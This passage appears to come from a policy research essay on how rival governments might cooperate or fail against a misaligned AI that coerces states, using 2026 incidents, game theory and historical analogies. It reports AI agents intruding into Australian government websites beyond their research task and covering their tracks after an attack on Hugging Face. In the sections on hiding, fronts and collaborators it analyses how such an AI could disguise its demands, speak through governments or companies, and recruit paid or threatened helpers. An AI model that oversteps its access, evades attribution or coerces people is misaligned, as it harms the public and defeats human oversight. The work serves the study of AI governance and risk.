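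OpenAI identified the source. After news in July that its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, the company searched the records of billions of agent runs, and its security team had documented the Medicare intrusion by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. Five days later, the agency's staff confirmed that the portal had a weakness, but they had learned from OpenAI who had used it. At a parliamentary hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

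Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and ordered a forensic investigation with help from Australia's signals intelligence agency. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet began a review, and its *Terms of Reference* attribute the incident to "mis-aligned activity" by a non-public model during a research task, which is similar to OpenAI's explanation. In November Albanese announced plans for an AI safety regulator and a rule requiring companies to report misaligned behaviour quickly (Boston 25 News, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*).

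Australia treated the intrusion as a company's failure, not as an act of the United States. That was fairly easy because the two countries are allies, the company had come forward, and the damage was small. Even so, the first account of the incident changed. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, describing the contacts with three other government websites as apparently "entirely normal". OpenAI later confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, within at least five Australian government websites.

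China might not have accepted the same explanation. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, asked in Channel 4 News' *Comparing 2026 AI race to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis* (2026) what would happen if an American agent hacked a Chinese website, or the reverse. Each government would have to convince the other that it had not ordered the attack. This is hard because a government that had ordered the attack could also blame its AI.

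A milder case came in October, when outside researchers linked the Chinese company Tencent to a "fleet" of agents seeking information from a map app. According to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026), Tencent replied that the activity came from evaluations of other developers' models and that it had found no deliberate targeting. Outsiders can more easily check which company's agents were involved than what the company intended.

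During Xi's visit, the United States and China said they had set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, compared it to the Cold War "red phone" between the Kremlin and the White House, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that American officials announced the plan before the two leaders met, so the Australian news probably did not prompt it. Trump and Xi left the details for a summit in Shenzhen in mid-November.

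The channel is close to what RAND's players had wanted, and it could get an explanation to the other capital within hours. A government would probably also have to share some of the company's records to make the explanation believable.

The Australian case is also easier than one in which an AI coerces a state, because the agent was trying to complete its task and made no known attempt to blame anyone else. IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* reports that investigators found nearly 700 agents had taken part in the Hugging Face attack and tried to cover their tracks. OpenAI still had records of its own models to search. If a misaligned AI were running on stolen or secretly rented computers, there might be no company able to search its records and come forward.

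### Hiding and demanding

To coerce a state, an AI has to say what it wants, because the state cannot comply with a demand it does not know about, and that demand is a clue to who is making it. An AI that only wanted to cause damage, or to set two states against each other, could stay hidden indefinitely.

Suppose an unknown attacker tells a government to stop shutting down a group of data centres. Before the demand, the government thinks a rival state is the most likely culprit. It then considers how likely each suspect would be to make this demand. All the figures are invented.

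| Suspect | Chance of guilt before the demand | Chance that this suspect would make the demand | Chance of guilt after the demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival state | 50% | 5% | 16% |
| Criminals or terrorists | 30% | 5% | 9% |
| Misaligned AI | 20% | 60% | 75% |

The last column is the product of the two before it, divided by the sum of those products for all three suspects. For the AI, the product is 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12, and the sum is 0.16. With the losses assumed earlier, a government that put its rival's guilt at 50% would either wait or prepare against the rival, but at 16% it would cooperate with the rival. (This assumes that criminals, like an AI, are a threat that calls for cooperation.) The AI's demand therefore gives the two states a reason to work together.

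However, a state could make the same demand to disguise its own attack as an AI's. If the government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival would do this, the rival's share of the suspicion is 43% and the government goes back to waiting. The demand is therefore weaker evidence of who is attacking once governments expect each other to pose as AIs.

An AI could hide better by demanding something that many others want, such as money. In 2022 a criminal group calling itself Conti crippled Costa Rica's finance ministry and other agencies, and demanded $10 million, later $20 million. The government refused to pay, but it took the threat seriously enough to declare a national emergency, even though the members hid behind the group's name. An AI that made such a demand would look like another criminal gang, and it could spend the money on computers. The disguise would not work if the AI told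 a government to abandon its safety laws, because a criminal gang would have little reason to demand that.

Hiding also benefits the AI, because third parties cannot punish a threatener they cannot identify. In the earlier example, a threatener with B = 15, K = 10 and R = 10 held back because K + R was 20, more than B. If the chance that anyone identifies it is only 40%, the expected value of R falls to 4. K + R is then 14, less than B, so the threatener acts.

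But the target must also believe that conceding would help. If it cannot tell whether the party making the demand is the one that attacked it, it has less reason to expect the attacks to stop, so a rises. In the original example, with H = 100, q = 0.30 and D = 20, the target conceded when a was 0.05. If a rises to 0.12, the left side of the target's condition falls to 18, below D, and it resists, unless the attacker's anonymity also raises its estimate of q. An AI that hides may therefore be more willing to do harm but less able to win concessions by offering to stop.

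The AI could try proving its identity to the target alone, so that the target would know whom it was dealing with while its allies went on suspecting each other. This would work only as long as the target kept quiet, so the AI would also have to demand secrecy. A frightened government might agree. If it told its allies instead, it would have to persuade them that the message was real, but it could give them the AI's proof.

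### Speaking through a front

Perhaps the AI could avoid the problem by having a front make the demand. The front would have to be a party that would plausibly want what is demanded and could plausibly carry out the threat.

A government makes the most convincing front for an AI, because governments already demand computer chips, trade concessions and changes in each other's laws. If ministers under an AI's influence told a neighbour to hand over advanced chips or lose its electricity, few people would suspect that an AI was behind the threat. But the neighbour and its allies would know which government to blame. If the ministers still made the decisions, they might keep the chips for themselves. Pressure like that at Suez could also restrain them, so the AI would lose much of what it gained by hiding.

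Punishing a government that speaks for an AI might do little to the AI itself. If the AI could find another government to speak for it, the coalition would have directed its effort at the wrong party. The coalition might also have frightened the punished government into depending more heavily on the AI for protection.

An invented group would be easier to use as a front than a state, since it has no territory or trade to lose. North Korea seems to have tried this in 2014, when hackers calling themselves the Guardians of Peace attacked the film company Sony Pictures. They demanded that Sony withdraw *The Interview*, a comedy about assassinating Kim Jong Un, and later threatened cinemas. North Korea had complained about the film months before, so the front did not hide who gained from the demand, and suspicion fell on North Korea early. Sony still gave in for a few days, cancelling the film's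 planned release and then reversing course after President Obama criticised the decision. The FBI named North Korea as the culprit 25 days after the attack came to light, but North Korea denied responsibility.

A small group also becomes less believable when it makes larger threats. If an unknown activist group could switch off a country's power, investigators would ask who was helping it. A group that campaigned for AI rights might plausibly demand that states stop shutting down AI systems, but investigators would then look first at the AI systems that stood to gain.

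A company has offices, bank accounts and executives whom the police can arrest, so it could not openly threaten to attack a power grid. But it could warn that it would withdraw a service or move its investment abroad, as companies often do legally. A government might give way without suspecting that anyone but the company wanted the concession. The AI would be limited to the harm the company could do by withdrawing, which could still be considerable if hospitals or banks relied on the company's services.

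Whichever front it used, the AI would still need to receive what it demanded. Governments can try to trace where chips go and who uses the electricity to run them. They would have much less to trace if the AI demanded only that they drop an investigation or not pass a law.

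## Why rival governments may fail to act together

Governments may fail to act together even when they all know that an AI is making the threats and it has offered none of them a separate deal. A state may hope to benefit from a defence that others provide, or wait for a better-placed state to take the risk. It may fear that a rival will gain more from the joint effort than it will, or its leaders may be too divided to decide anything. Governments had these problems long before AI, and each needs a different remedy.

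### A defence shared by five states

Free riding means benefiting from a defence while leaving others to provide it. Suppose an AI threatens five states, and each has a 40% chance of losing 100 if none of them acts. A state that joins a common defence loses 6, perhaps because it has to close data centres that the AI is using. Each state that joins lowers the chance of losing 100 by five percentage points for all five states, including those that don't join. The table shows one state's average loss, using these invented numbers.

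| How many of the other four join | Loss if this state stays out | Loss if this state joins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 41 |
| 1 | 35 | 36 |
| 2 | 30 | 31 |
| 3 | 25 | 26 |
| 4 | 20 | 21 |

A state that joins gives up 6, and its contribution saves it only 5, so joining leaves it 1 worse off whatever the others do. All five states therefore stay out, and each expects to lose 40. But each contribution saves the five states 25 in total, and if they all joined, each would lose only 21.

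A small inducement would change this. If members shut non-members out of something worth 2, such as shared software repairs, every state would do better by joining. A state with more to lose might join without any inducement. If its possible loss were 130, contributing 6 would save it 6.5. Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser used this reasoning in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966) to explain why the largest members of NATO carried a disproportionate share of its costs. The United States and China, which have most of the world's advanced data centres, might therefore act against an AI even if smaller states did nothing.

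The five could also sign a treaty that takes effect only if they all join. Each state would then sign, because refusing would mean losing 40 instead of 21. But any one government could block the treaty, out of stubbornness or because it wanted to be paid. If they lowered the threshold to four, each member would lose 26 and the state outside would lose 20. Every state would prefer this treaty to having no defence, but would most like to be the one outside it.

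### Waiting for another state to act

Political scientists call it buck-passing when a state holds back in the hope that another state will have to confront the danger. This can happen even when one state could do the whole job, and would do it if it were alone.

Suppose an AI threatens five states, and any one of them could end the threat for all by cutting the power to the AI's main data centre. The state that did so would lose 30 units to the AI's retaliation, but if nobody acts, each state loses 40. A state facing the AI alone would act, but each of the five would prefer that another state did, because it would then lose nothing itself. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann named this problem the volunteer's dilemma in 1985.

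Suppose five states decide at the same moment without consulting, and each loses 30 if it acts, 40 if nobody acts, and nothing if only others act. A state expects to lose as much by waiting as by acting when it sees a 75% chance that nobody else will act, because 0.75 × 40 = 30. That means each of the other four has about a 7% chance of acting. The chance that all five wait is then 70%. With only two states it would be 56%, so having more possible rescuers makes a rescue less likely.

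Governments can consult, and it would also be stable for one of them to act while the rest waited, but agreeing on which one is difficult. They could choose it in advance and share the loss. If the other four each compensated it by 6, each of the five would lose 6, and all would be far better off than if nobody acted.

The end of China's Warring States period shows how badly waiting can turn out. Between 230 and 221 BCE, Qin conquered its six remaining rivals one after another. Qi stayed out while the other five fell, then surrendered with hardly a fight. Qin had bribed officials in Qi, so this was partly the kind of wedge strategy described earlier. But Qi was also the furthest east, a long way from Qin, and its rulers had reason to hope that the states in between would do the fighting.

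### When a rival would gain more

A government may refuse a joint effort that would make it safer because the effort would help a rival even more. Suppose joint inspections of data centres would be worth 10 to the United States and 18 to China, because China would learn more from seeing American machines than the reverse. If Washington counts each point of the difference as a loss of k to itself, it values the inspections at

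10 − 8k

Washington refuses if k is more than 1.25. Now suppose an AI threatens both countries, making the inspections worth 20 more to each. The difference is still 8, so Washington values the inspections at 30 − 8k and refuses only if k is more than 3.75. A larger shared danger therefore makes this fear less of an obstacle, provided the danger is about equally bad for both.

President Trump expressed this fear after meeting President Xi in September 2026. He put the American lead in AI at a year or more and said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* also reports that he accused China of wanting to stop American progress. He still agreed to the channel for AI incidents, which requires much less sharing than inspections would.

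The fear grows if a government thinks the first country to build a very capable AI will dominate the rest. *Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that, in one RAND exercise, players who expected such an advantage wanted a more aggressive American response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 runs of a different game over four years. The people who ran it came to think that AI races are destabilising and that international cooperation is crucial to avoiding a catastrophe. Their impressions are useful, but the players were not governments, and the designers had built a race into the game.

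In a mathematical model of the race, also from RAND, countries keep having reasons to speed up until they can coordinate on the basis of common knowledge of the global risks. Common knowledge requires that both governments are worried, that each knows the other is worried, and that each knows the other is aware of its own worry. A joint announcement might achieve this, but a secret intelligence report in each capital would not.

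### Governments divided at home

The political scientist Randall Schweller studied states that saw a dangerous power rising and responded late, weakly or not at all. In *Unanswered Threats* (2004) he calls this underbalancing and traces it to domestic politics. In his account, leaders may disagree about the threat or how to respond, they may be split into hostile factions, society may be divided, or the government may be at risk of falling if it demands sacrifices. A government facing several of these problems may do too little even when the danger is plain to outsiders.

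France in the 1930s is one of his main cases. Governments changed often, the left and right disagreed about which foreign power to fear, and some conservatives feared French socialists more than Hitler. His argument explains how a state can fail to defend itself, but he chose cases in which states had failed, so it can't show how often this happens. Historians also disagree about Britain in the same years. Norrin Ripsman and Jack Levy argued in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?* (2008) that British leaders understood the German threat well and were delaying a confrontation until they had rearmed.

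An AI could divide a country without trying to. Companies and investors who profit from its services would have reasons to doubt that it was dangerous, while security officials would have reasons to assume the worst. People whose hospitals relied on it might want their government to settle with it.

If the United States offered China a joint plan against an AI, Chinese negotiators would have to consider how long the American side would stick to it. Political divisions in the United States already create some uncertainty for Beijing. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, officials in Beijing attributed new American limits on chips in November 2026 to divisions within the Trump administration. Yun Sun of the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, expects the newly elected Congress to complicate policy through hearings and investigations,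 though she told VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) that the resulting uncertainty for Beijing was "not unlimited".

### How often coalitions stop a rising power

According to balance-of-power theory, states tend to combine against any state that threatens to dominate them all. Most of the evidence for it came from modern Europe, where coalitions defeated Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler. *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007), by William Wohlforth and eight co-authors, compares eight cases from outside modern Europe spanning more than 2,000 years, including the rise of Assyria, Rome and Qin.

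One study of past state systems found that one state often came to dominate its system and stayed dominant, and that when no state did, coalitions explained little of the outcome. Each state left the fighting to others. States often could not tell which power would become the main danger until it was too strong. They were also slow to copy the reforms that had made it strong, because those reforms threatened powerful people at home. Difficulty governing the places it had taken often limited a conqueror. In other cases, new states at the edge of the system became strong enough to resist.

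If that is right, an AI that could copy itself may be more dangerous than a conquering state in one respect, because it might not need the loyal governors and tax collectors that Qin needed. It might also gain influence so gradually that governments disagreed for years about whether it was a threat.

The European evidence is more encouraging, but only for coalitions against land powers. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (2010), Jack Levy and William Thompson compared five centuries of alliances and found that coalitions against the leading land power were frequent in Europe, while those against the leading sea power were much rarer. States were more likely to ally with the sea power than against it. Levy and Thompson argue that sea powers such as Britain mostly wanted access to markets, and that this frightened other great powers less than a large army on their borders.

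An AI could resemble either kind. One that sold useful services and asked only for computing power would have no territory and no army at anyone's border, so governments might treat it as a strong partner worth having, as they treated Britain. An AI that had just attacked a power grid would look more like Napoleon. But in most of these cases, coalitions formed against states that were conquering others, and conquest is a more visible danger than a demand backed by a threat.

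### Rivals against smallpox

Rival governments have sometimes worked together against a danger that neither had caused. In 1958 the Soviet Union proposed that the World Health Organization eradicate smallpox. Progress was slow until 1967, when an American, D. A. Henderson, began leading an intensified campaign. The disease was then killing around two million people a year. The Soviet Union donated more than 1.4 billion doses of vaccine to the programme, and the United States paid for vaccination in much of West and Central Africa. The last natural case was in Somalia in October 1977.

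The five-state example helps explain why this worked. In the late 1960s the United States was spending roughly $150 million a year to protect itself from smallpox, which it had already eliminated at home. That was several times what it would give to the whole international campaign. It therefore stood to gain more than it spent, and had a reason to contribute whatever the Soviet Union did. The Soviet Union had also eliminated smallpox at home but kept importing cases from its neighbours. Vaccinating villages in India gave neither superpower a military advantage over the other.

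Even so, the cooperation against smallpox took two decades, and Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, later revealed that the Soviet Union had been producing the virus as a weapon. A government can sincerely help to remove a shared danger while keeping some of it for use against its partners. With AI this temptation would probably be stronger, because a captured system would be useful for many things besides war. An AI that makes demands could also reach an understanding with one government at the others' expense, which was not possible with smallpox.

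### The agreements of late 2026

By the end of 2026 governments had begun to agree on how to warn each other about dangerous AI, but none had promised to act together if an AI made threats. On 9 November France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, together with ten companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States took part in the meeting through its Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, but did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). Britain and Japan also attended without signing, and China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

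The signatories declare in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. They promise a common way to evaluate advanced models, with attention to loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), they also promise better early warning of serious incidents and will consider creating a special mechanism for international cooperation. The companies agreed to have ways to shut down their systems.

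These promises would help governments notice a misaligned AI, and the shutdown mechanisms might let a company stop one. But the signatories set no shared limits on risk, and the two countries with the most computing power did not sign. Those two countries can still benefit from the warnings, much like the states in the example that let others pay.

Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on all countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). He has no power to make any government join it.

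The United States and China have dealt with each other directly. Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said he expected them to compare methods for testing advanced models and keeping people in control of them. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes him as saying that the two countries' interests would "not always coincide". VOA pointed out that his remarks left it unclear whether the incident channel they had agreed on in September was working.

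Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed to keep a human involved in any major military action, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI in general terms. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work or how anyone would check it. The understanding would make an accidental war between the two countries less likely, which matters if an AI tries to provoke one, but it doesn't cover what they would do about an AI that neither controlled.

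The United States and China were still competing that same week. On 16 November the American Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries' data centres, and China threatened countermeasures. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him room to approve talks, but called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely".

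A dispute over distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one, complicates even joint testing of models. In September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique. Joint testing would be most useful if each side could question the other's best models at length, but a company needs the same access to distil them. American officials who believe that China is already copying their models will be slow to offer more access, even to find out whether a model is dangerous.

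### What officials have prepared for

Governments would also have to agree that an emergency had begun. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that governments had no common framework for analysing a loss of control, and that nobody had set clear thresholds for when one should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition and on signs to look for. Without a shared definition, a cautious government might want to shut down data centres while its neighbours still regarded the same events as a software fault, and the delay would favour the AI.

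*Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* (Arnold, Doll and colleagues, 2026) describes seven games that RAND ran between June 2025 and April 2026. In the games, China stirred up American anger about AI and job losses, and the crisis escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players thought the United States and its allies could respond better if they identified the attacker and answered together, but found that these governments lacked the mechanisms to do so. If friendly governments lack a way to do this against China, a familiar opponent, they are unlikely to have one ready for an AI.

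RAND also synthesized 26 games from June 2025 to February 2026, including scenarios about energy in Europe and on the Korean peninsula. Its account focuses on the preparations players wanted for a period when people might lose technical control of AI. Those preferences can guide planning, but they don't show whether rival governments would cooperate, because the players didn't have to respond to a real rival.

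### Deterring rivals by threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a proposal meant to work without an agreement between governments. The paper calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

The argument starts with a country racing to build superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly every kind of thinking. The country could dominate its rivals if it keeps control of the system, but everyone is in danger if it loses control. The rivals therefore have a reason to disable the project before it succeeds, and they probably could, because large data centres are hard to protect from hackers, insiders and missiles. Building one underground would take years longer and cost far more. A government that understands this will expect sabotage and won't attempt the race.

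Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of possible attacks. It starts with spying, then moves to secret sabotage, such as damaging a model during training, and to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply. The next steps are missile strikes on those sites and, finally, attacks on other targets. They argue that the superpowers are already in this situation, and that it requires no lengthy treaty negotiations because a single alarmed rival is enough to trigger an attack.

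A state that could disable a dangerous project alone would avoid the problem of free riding, because it would not need contributions from other states and would protect itself by acting. Some of the preparations could also help against a misaligned AI, since governments would know where the main data centres were and how to turn them off. Hendrycks and colleagues also favour inspections and off-switches that countries operate jointly, which would help if the AI was running in places covered by these measures.

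But MAIM is meant to deter governments before they build a dangerous AI. An AI that is already making demands may be running in many countries at once, so sabotage by one state might remove only part of it. The states would again have to combine their efforts, or might each wait for the others to act.

Secret sabotage would also make it harder to tell who was responsible for a failure. Hendrycks and colleagues see the unpredictability of training runs as an advantage because it gives cover to cyberattacks. During an AI crisis the same cover would help the AI, since a government whose data centre failed could suspect its rival rather than the AI. A misaligned AI might also discover the hidden access that governments had prepared against each other.

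MAIM could also discourage warnings. Suppose a company has lost control of an AI, and its government thinks there is a 50% chance of losing 100 if it handles the problem alone. Asking other countries for help cuts that chance to 20%, but it may also convince a rival that the country's AI projects are too dangerous. The rival might then attack its data centres, causing a loss of 80. The expected loss is 50 if the government stays silent, and 20 plus 80 times the chance of an attack if it asks for help. It therefore asks only if it thinks the chance of an attack is below 37.5%. These figures are invented, but any country that announces it will sabotage projects it considers out of control faces this problem, because its threat discourages warnings from the countries it most needs to hear from.

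Rivals could reduce the problem by promising not to attack a country that reported an accident quickly and let inspectors in. This would require some trust and a treaty or something close to it. Knowing when a project counted as dangerous would also help. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so governments are likely to disagree about who is ahead.

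Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will make actual sabotage unnecessary. But in the simplest model of the race in RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, the United States and China sabotage each other even though cooperation would bring them the highest economic growth, because each has reason to sabotage whatever the other does. Two countries that were already damaging each other's data centres would find it hard to work together against a coercive AI. MAIM would therefore probably hinder a joint response unless the inspections and shared off-switches were in place first, and so far there is no agreement on either.

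### Would an open threat unite them?

President Reagan told the United Nations in 1987 that the world's differences would quickly vanish if it faced an alien threat. An AI that openly threatened several governments would come closer to such a threat than anything before it, and would remove much of the doubt about whether the danger was real. In a RAND game, players fighting a robot insurgency wanted to work with China once they believed an AI was responsible.

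There is good historical evidence that a direct attack can turn enemies into allies. Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941. Three weeks later, Britain and the Soviet Union signed an agreement that neither would make a separate peace, although British leaders had loathed the Soviet government for two decades. The two states did not trust each other much, but each needed the other's army to survive.

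Accidents can have a similar effect. Chatham House (2026), the British think tank, argues that an AI crisis could briefly allow cooperation that had seemed impossible. It cites the nuclear safety agreements that followed the 1986 Chernobyl disaster and the banking rules that followed the 2007–08 financial crisis.

The United States and China also seem to be moving toward a similar view of the risks. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* cites Xi's concern about "technological loss of control" and a 2025 Chinese emergency plan that lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. It also describes a US executive order strengthening oversight of the most advanced models, issued after Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) adds that China issued guidance in September 2025 on responding to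 generative AI security emergencies. Each government would be preparing mainly for its own emergencies, but each would at least have officials who knew what the other side was talking about.

Cases of governments failing to unite against an obvious threat are just as easy to find. Napoleon openly threatened the other European powers, yet France beat five coalitions before Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia all fought it together in 1813. Until then, at least one of them had usually made peace or stayed neutral. They didn't promise to refuse separate peace deals until March 1814, when they were already close to Paris.

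In 2020 COVID-19 threatened every country, yet relations between the United States and China got worse. Each blamed the other for the outbreak, governments competed for masks and vaccines, and the United States gave notice that it would leave the World Health Organization. Blame would also be a problem if an AI coerced states. If an American company had built the AI, China might hold Washington responsible for the damage, and Washington might hesitate to hand over the records and model files that Chinese engineers needed to fight the AI.

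Arthur Stein reviewed research on outside threats in *Conflict and Cohesion* (1976) and concluded that they unite a group only if they affect all its members in much the same way and the group believes it can do something useful about them. Smallpox campaigners, for example, had a vaccine, and the allies of 1941 had armies. An open threat from an AI would give governments a strong reason to act together if they believed that doing so could shut it down. Otherwise, the same threat might lead each government to seek its own deal with the AI.

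An AI would have reason to avoid threatening every country at once, because a shared threat could unite them. It could instead make a small demand of one country, and the others might decide that it wasn't their problem.

Rival governments may also have too little time to reach an agreement. In most cases of successful cooperation, they had some. Governments adopted the nuclear safety conventions five months after Chernobyl, when the reactor was no longer burning. Britain and the Soviet Union could take three weeks over their agreement because the Soviet army kept fighting in the meantime. If an AI set a deadline of a few days, governments could rely only on arrangements they had already made.

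## People who work for a coercing AI

Governments that agree to resist an AI still depend on their own citizens not to help it. Software can't install a cooling pump or guard a building, so for now an AI would need people for such work. These people would be collaborators, meaning that their help advances the coercer's aims whether or not they know whom they are helping. A company can also collaborate, but only while enough of its staff go along.

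### Why people help

People help a coercer for different reasons, and the reason largely determines whether their own state can win them back.

| Collaborator | Knows an AI is asking? | Reason for helping | What might end the help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceived | No | Thinks the task is harmless or that someone else wants it | Evidence of who is really asking |
| Paid | Sometimes | Money | Blocked payments, a better offer or a likely penalty |
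| Threatened | Often | Fear of what the AI will do to them | Protection and a safe way to report the threat |
| Convinced | Yes | Thinks the AI is right, or cares about it | Disappointment with the AI |
| Ambitious | Yes | Expects to gain power by using the AI | Proof that they do not control it |

People deceived about who they are working for are probably the easiest to win back, because many would stop as soon as they found out. They would have to believe the warning first, though. Some would also have broken the law already, and if the AI threatened to expose them, they would have a new reason to carry on.

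Suppose someone helping a coercing AI sees a 20% chance of being caught and spending ten years in prison, which averages out to two years for staying silent. The helper will stay silent if a court would give five years for confessing, but would do better to confess if the sentence were one year. A state that wants helpers to come forward therefore has to treat those who do much better than those it catches. A permanent offer of pardon would tempt people to help first and confess later, so the offer should cover only what they did before the state announced it.

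Paid helpers can compare offers, so a government could outbid an AI for one essential engineer. It couldn't do this for thousands of casual workers, and would do better to block the AI's payments to them. People acting under threat need protection, and officials need to know that reporting blackmail won't end their careers. Even with these measures, a government can't take back a secret that the AI has already published.

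People who help the AI out of conviction or ambition are harder to win back because they help it knowingly and willingly. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) is mainly about people who seize power using AI systems that really are loyal to them. But it adds that someone might attempt a coup with secretly misaligned systems, and might succeed for a while before the systems took power themselves. Evidence that the AI was deceiving such a person might win them back if it came early, but after an attempted coup they would have little to go back to.

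### Occupied France and Norway

Wartime occupation is the best historical test, because occupiers needed work from millions of people who mostly did not want them there. After France's defeat in June 1940, a French government in Vichy kept running the ministries, courts and police, even in the part of the country that German troops occupied. In mid-1942 there were fewer than 3,000 German police in occupied France, compared with a French force of roughly 100,000.

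On 16 and 17 July 1942 about 4,500 French policemen arrested some 13,000 Jews in and around Paris for deportation. René Bousquet, who ran the Vichy police, was an ambitious collaborator who had agreed to the arrests partly because he thought the Germans would leave his force under French command in return. The police had listed more than 27,000 people but found fewer than half of them, in part because some policemen had warned people in advance.

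Norway had far more German soldiers, over 300,000 in a country of three million, but they were there mainly to stop a British landing. Norwegian officials and police did much of the daily work of government. Vidkun Quisling, the leader of a small fascist party, declared himself prime minister on the day Germany invaded in April 1940. The Germans dropped him within a week because hardly anyone would obey him, then put him back in office in February 1942.

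Within days Quisling ordered all teachers to join a new organisation that would bring his party's ideas into the schools. At least 8,000 teachers, a clear majority, refused in writing. The police arrested about 1,100 and sent hundreds to forced labour in the Arctic, but the others held out. Quisling gave up the plan, and the prisoners were home by the end of the year. That same autumn, Norwegian policemen helped arrest the country's Jews, and on 26 November a German ship left Oslo with more than 500 of them.

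A secret committee had told the teachers what to write, so each knew that colleagues were sending the same letter, and parents and clergy supported them. A policeman, by contrast, received his orders at short notice from superiors who often belonged to Quisling's party. People seem to have been much more likely to refuse when they expected others to refuse too.

In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), the political scientist Peter Liberman concluded that a conqueror can often profit from an industrial society if it is ruthless enough. Germany took roughly a third of France's national income in 1941 and 1942, and more in 1943. People in a modern economy need wages and food, so most of them keep working, and the railways and telephones that make the economy productive also help a small police force control the population. Resistance also suffers from free riding, because people can benefit from it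 without taking part.

Occupiers do worse when people can afford to refuse to work for them. In January 1923 French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main coal region, to collect unpaid reparations. Miners, railwaymen and officials refused, and the German government paid their wages by printing money. They kept refusing until September, by which time inflation had made the money almost worthless.

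A state that an AI has threatened but not conquered still has its police and courts, so anyone who helps the AI risks arrest from the first day, unlike a French policeman who helped the German occupiers in 1942. But this risk deters people only while the government keeps refusing the AI's demands. If the government gives in, its officials may carry out those demands as ordinary orders, and many will do so simply because it is their job.

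### What made collaboration stop

French officials became less willing to help Germany as they stopped expecting it to win. In November 1942 the Allies landed in North Africa and German troops occupied the rest of France, so Vichy could no longer claim to be protecting an unoccupied zone. From February 1943 Vichy also forced young Frenchmen to work in Germany. Many went into hiding, sometimes with the help of officials who had been obedient until then. On 15 August 1944, as Allied armies approached, the Paris police, who had made the arrests of July 1942, went on strike. Four days later they seized their own headquarters and fought the Germans.

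People who changed sides also needed an authority that would accept them. Norway had a government in exile in London, and Charles de Gaulle led a French committee in Algiers. In 1943 Pierre Pucheu, a former Vichy interior minister, travelled to North Africa to join the Allies. The French authorities there arrested him, tried him and had him shot in March 1944. His execution was a warning to other officials to stop serving Vichy, but it also showed the most senior ones that changing sides might not save them.

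Some of the conditions that ended collaboration with Germany would be missing with an AI. Its helpers could not watch a front line move towards them, and if it might have hidden copies, they could not be sure it had lost even after a large defeat. Germany needed hundreds of thousands of workers, which turned whole families against it, while an AI might need only a few people and could treat them well. People helping it from home would have no colleagues to strike with and might never learn that others wanted to stop too.

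The target's own government, however, would still be in place and could offer collaborators a pardon, which they could accept without escaping abroad. An AI might also find fewer willing supporters at the start. Many French collaborators saw Germany as a defence against communism, and an AI that people had never heard of would need a comparable cause to attract them.

### Changing a mind and getting a signature

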